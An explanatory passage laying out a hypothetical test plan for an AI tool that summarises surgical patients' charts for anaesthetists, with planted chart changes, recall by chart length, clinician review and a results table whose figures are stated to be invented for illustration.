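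### A test plan for pre-operative summaries

Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise charts for anaesthetists before surgery. The anaesthetists first write a checklist of 20 items, such as allergies, blood thinners and earlier problems with anaesthesia. Before anyone sees a result, they decide the lowest recall they would accept for each item.

The hospital then draws 240 charts, 60 from each of four length groups: under 50,000 tokens, 50,000 to 150,000, 150,000 to 400,000, and longer. A clinician makes one of four changes to a copy of each chart, using each change 15 times per length group:

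- adding one mention of a difficult intubation to a letter from another hospital
- adding an allergy, a test that disproved it, and a later note that repeats it
- adding a note that staff stopped a blood thinner that the medication table shows they still give
- removing a heart scan report that a cardiologist's letter relies on, so that the summary should mention the gap

The software summarises each altered chart three times, with the same settings and document connections that staff will use. It also produces one summary of the unaltered chart and one of only the documents needed to detect the change. That makes 1,200 summaries in all. An LLM judge checks whether each summary reports the change, and clinicians check a sample of the judge's "yes" and "no" verdicts, weighted as in the scanner study.

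Planted changes can't show which ordinary facts the model leaves out, so two clinicians also read 20 unaltered charts in full and complete the checklist for each. If the charts average 75,000 words, each clinician will need five hours per chart, or 200 hours in total for both. This is probably the most expensive part of the test. The hospital can use the same charts to check the summaries claim by claim for invented facts.

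The table shows what the hospital should report, with invented results. Recall comes from the first run on each altered chart.

| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The evidence reached the model in 216 of 240 charts (90%) |
| Recall overall | 159 of 240 changes (66%) |
| Recall by item type | Disproved allergy 85%, intubation 75%, blood thinner 65%, missing scan 40% |
| Recall by length, shortest to longest | 85%, 75%, 60%, 45% |
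| Recall from the evidence alone | 204 of 240 (85%) |
| False alarms | Reported a conflict or gap that wasn't there in 12 of 240 unaltered charts (5%) |
| Consistency | All three runs agreed in 180 of 240 charts (75%) |
| Abstentions | "Not recorded" for 120 of 400 checklist items, of which 18 were in the chart (15%) |
| Invention | The chart did not support 15 of 500 statements (3%) |

The overall recall of 66% would be a poor guide for any particular chart. Each figure by type or length is based on 60 charts, so its margin of error is 9 to 13 points. Recall drops by far more than that from the shortest charts to the longest. Of the 81 missed changes, 24 never reached the model (coverage failures) and the other 57 did. When given only the relevant documents, the model still missed 36 changes, so better search alone wouldn't raise recall above about 85%.

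Test results should report abstentions separately because a single accuracy score can reward guessing. If "not recorded" always counts as a failure, inventing an answer instead can only raise the model's score. The hospital should count the 102 correct abstentions in the model's favor and the 18 wrong ones as declared omissions.

Based on these results, the hospital might allow the tool for charts under 50,000 tokens and have a pharmacist compare the notes with the medication table for every patient. It should keep the test charts away from the vendor and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the hospital connects a new document source.
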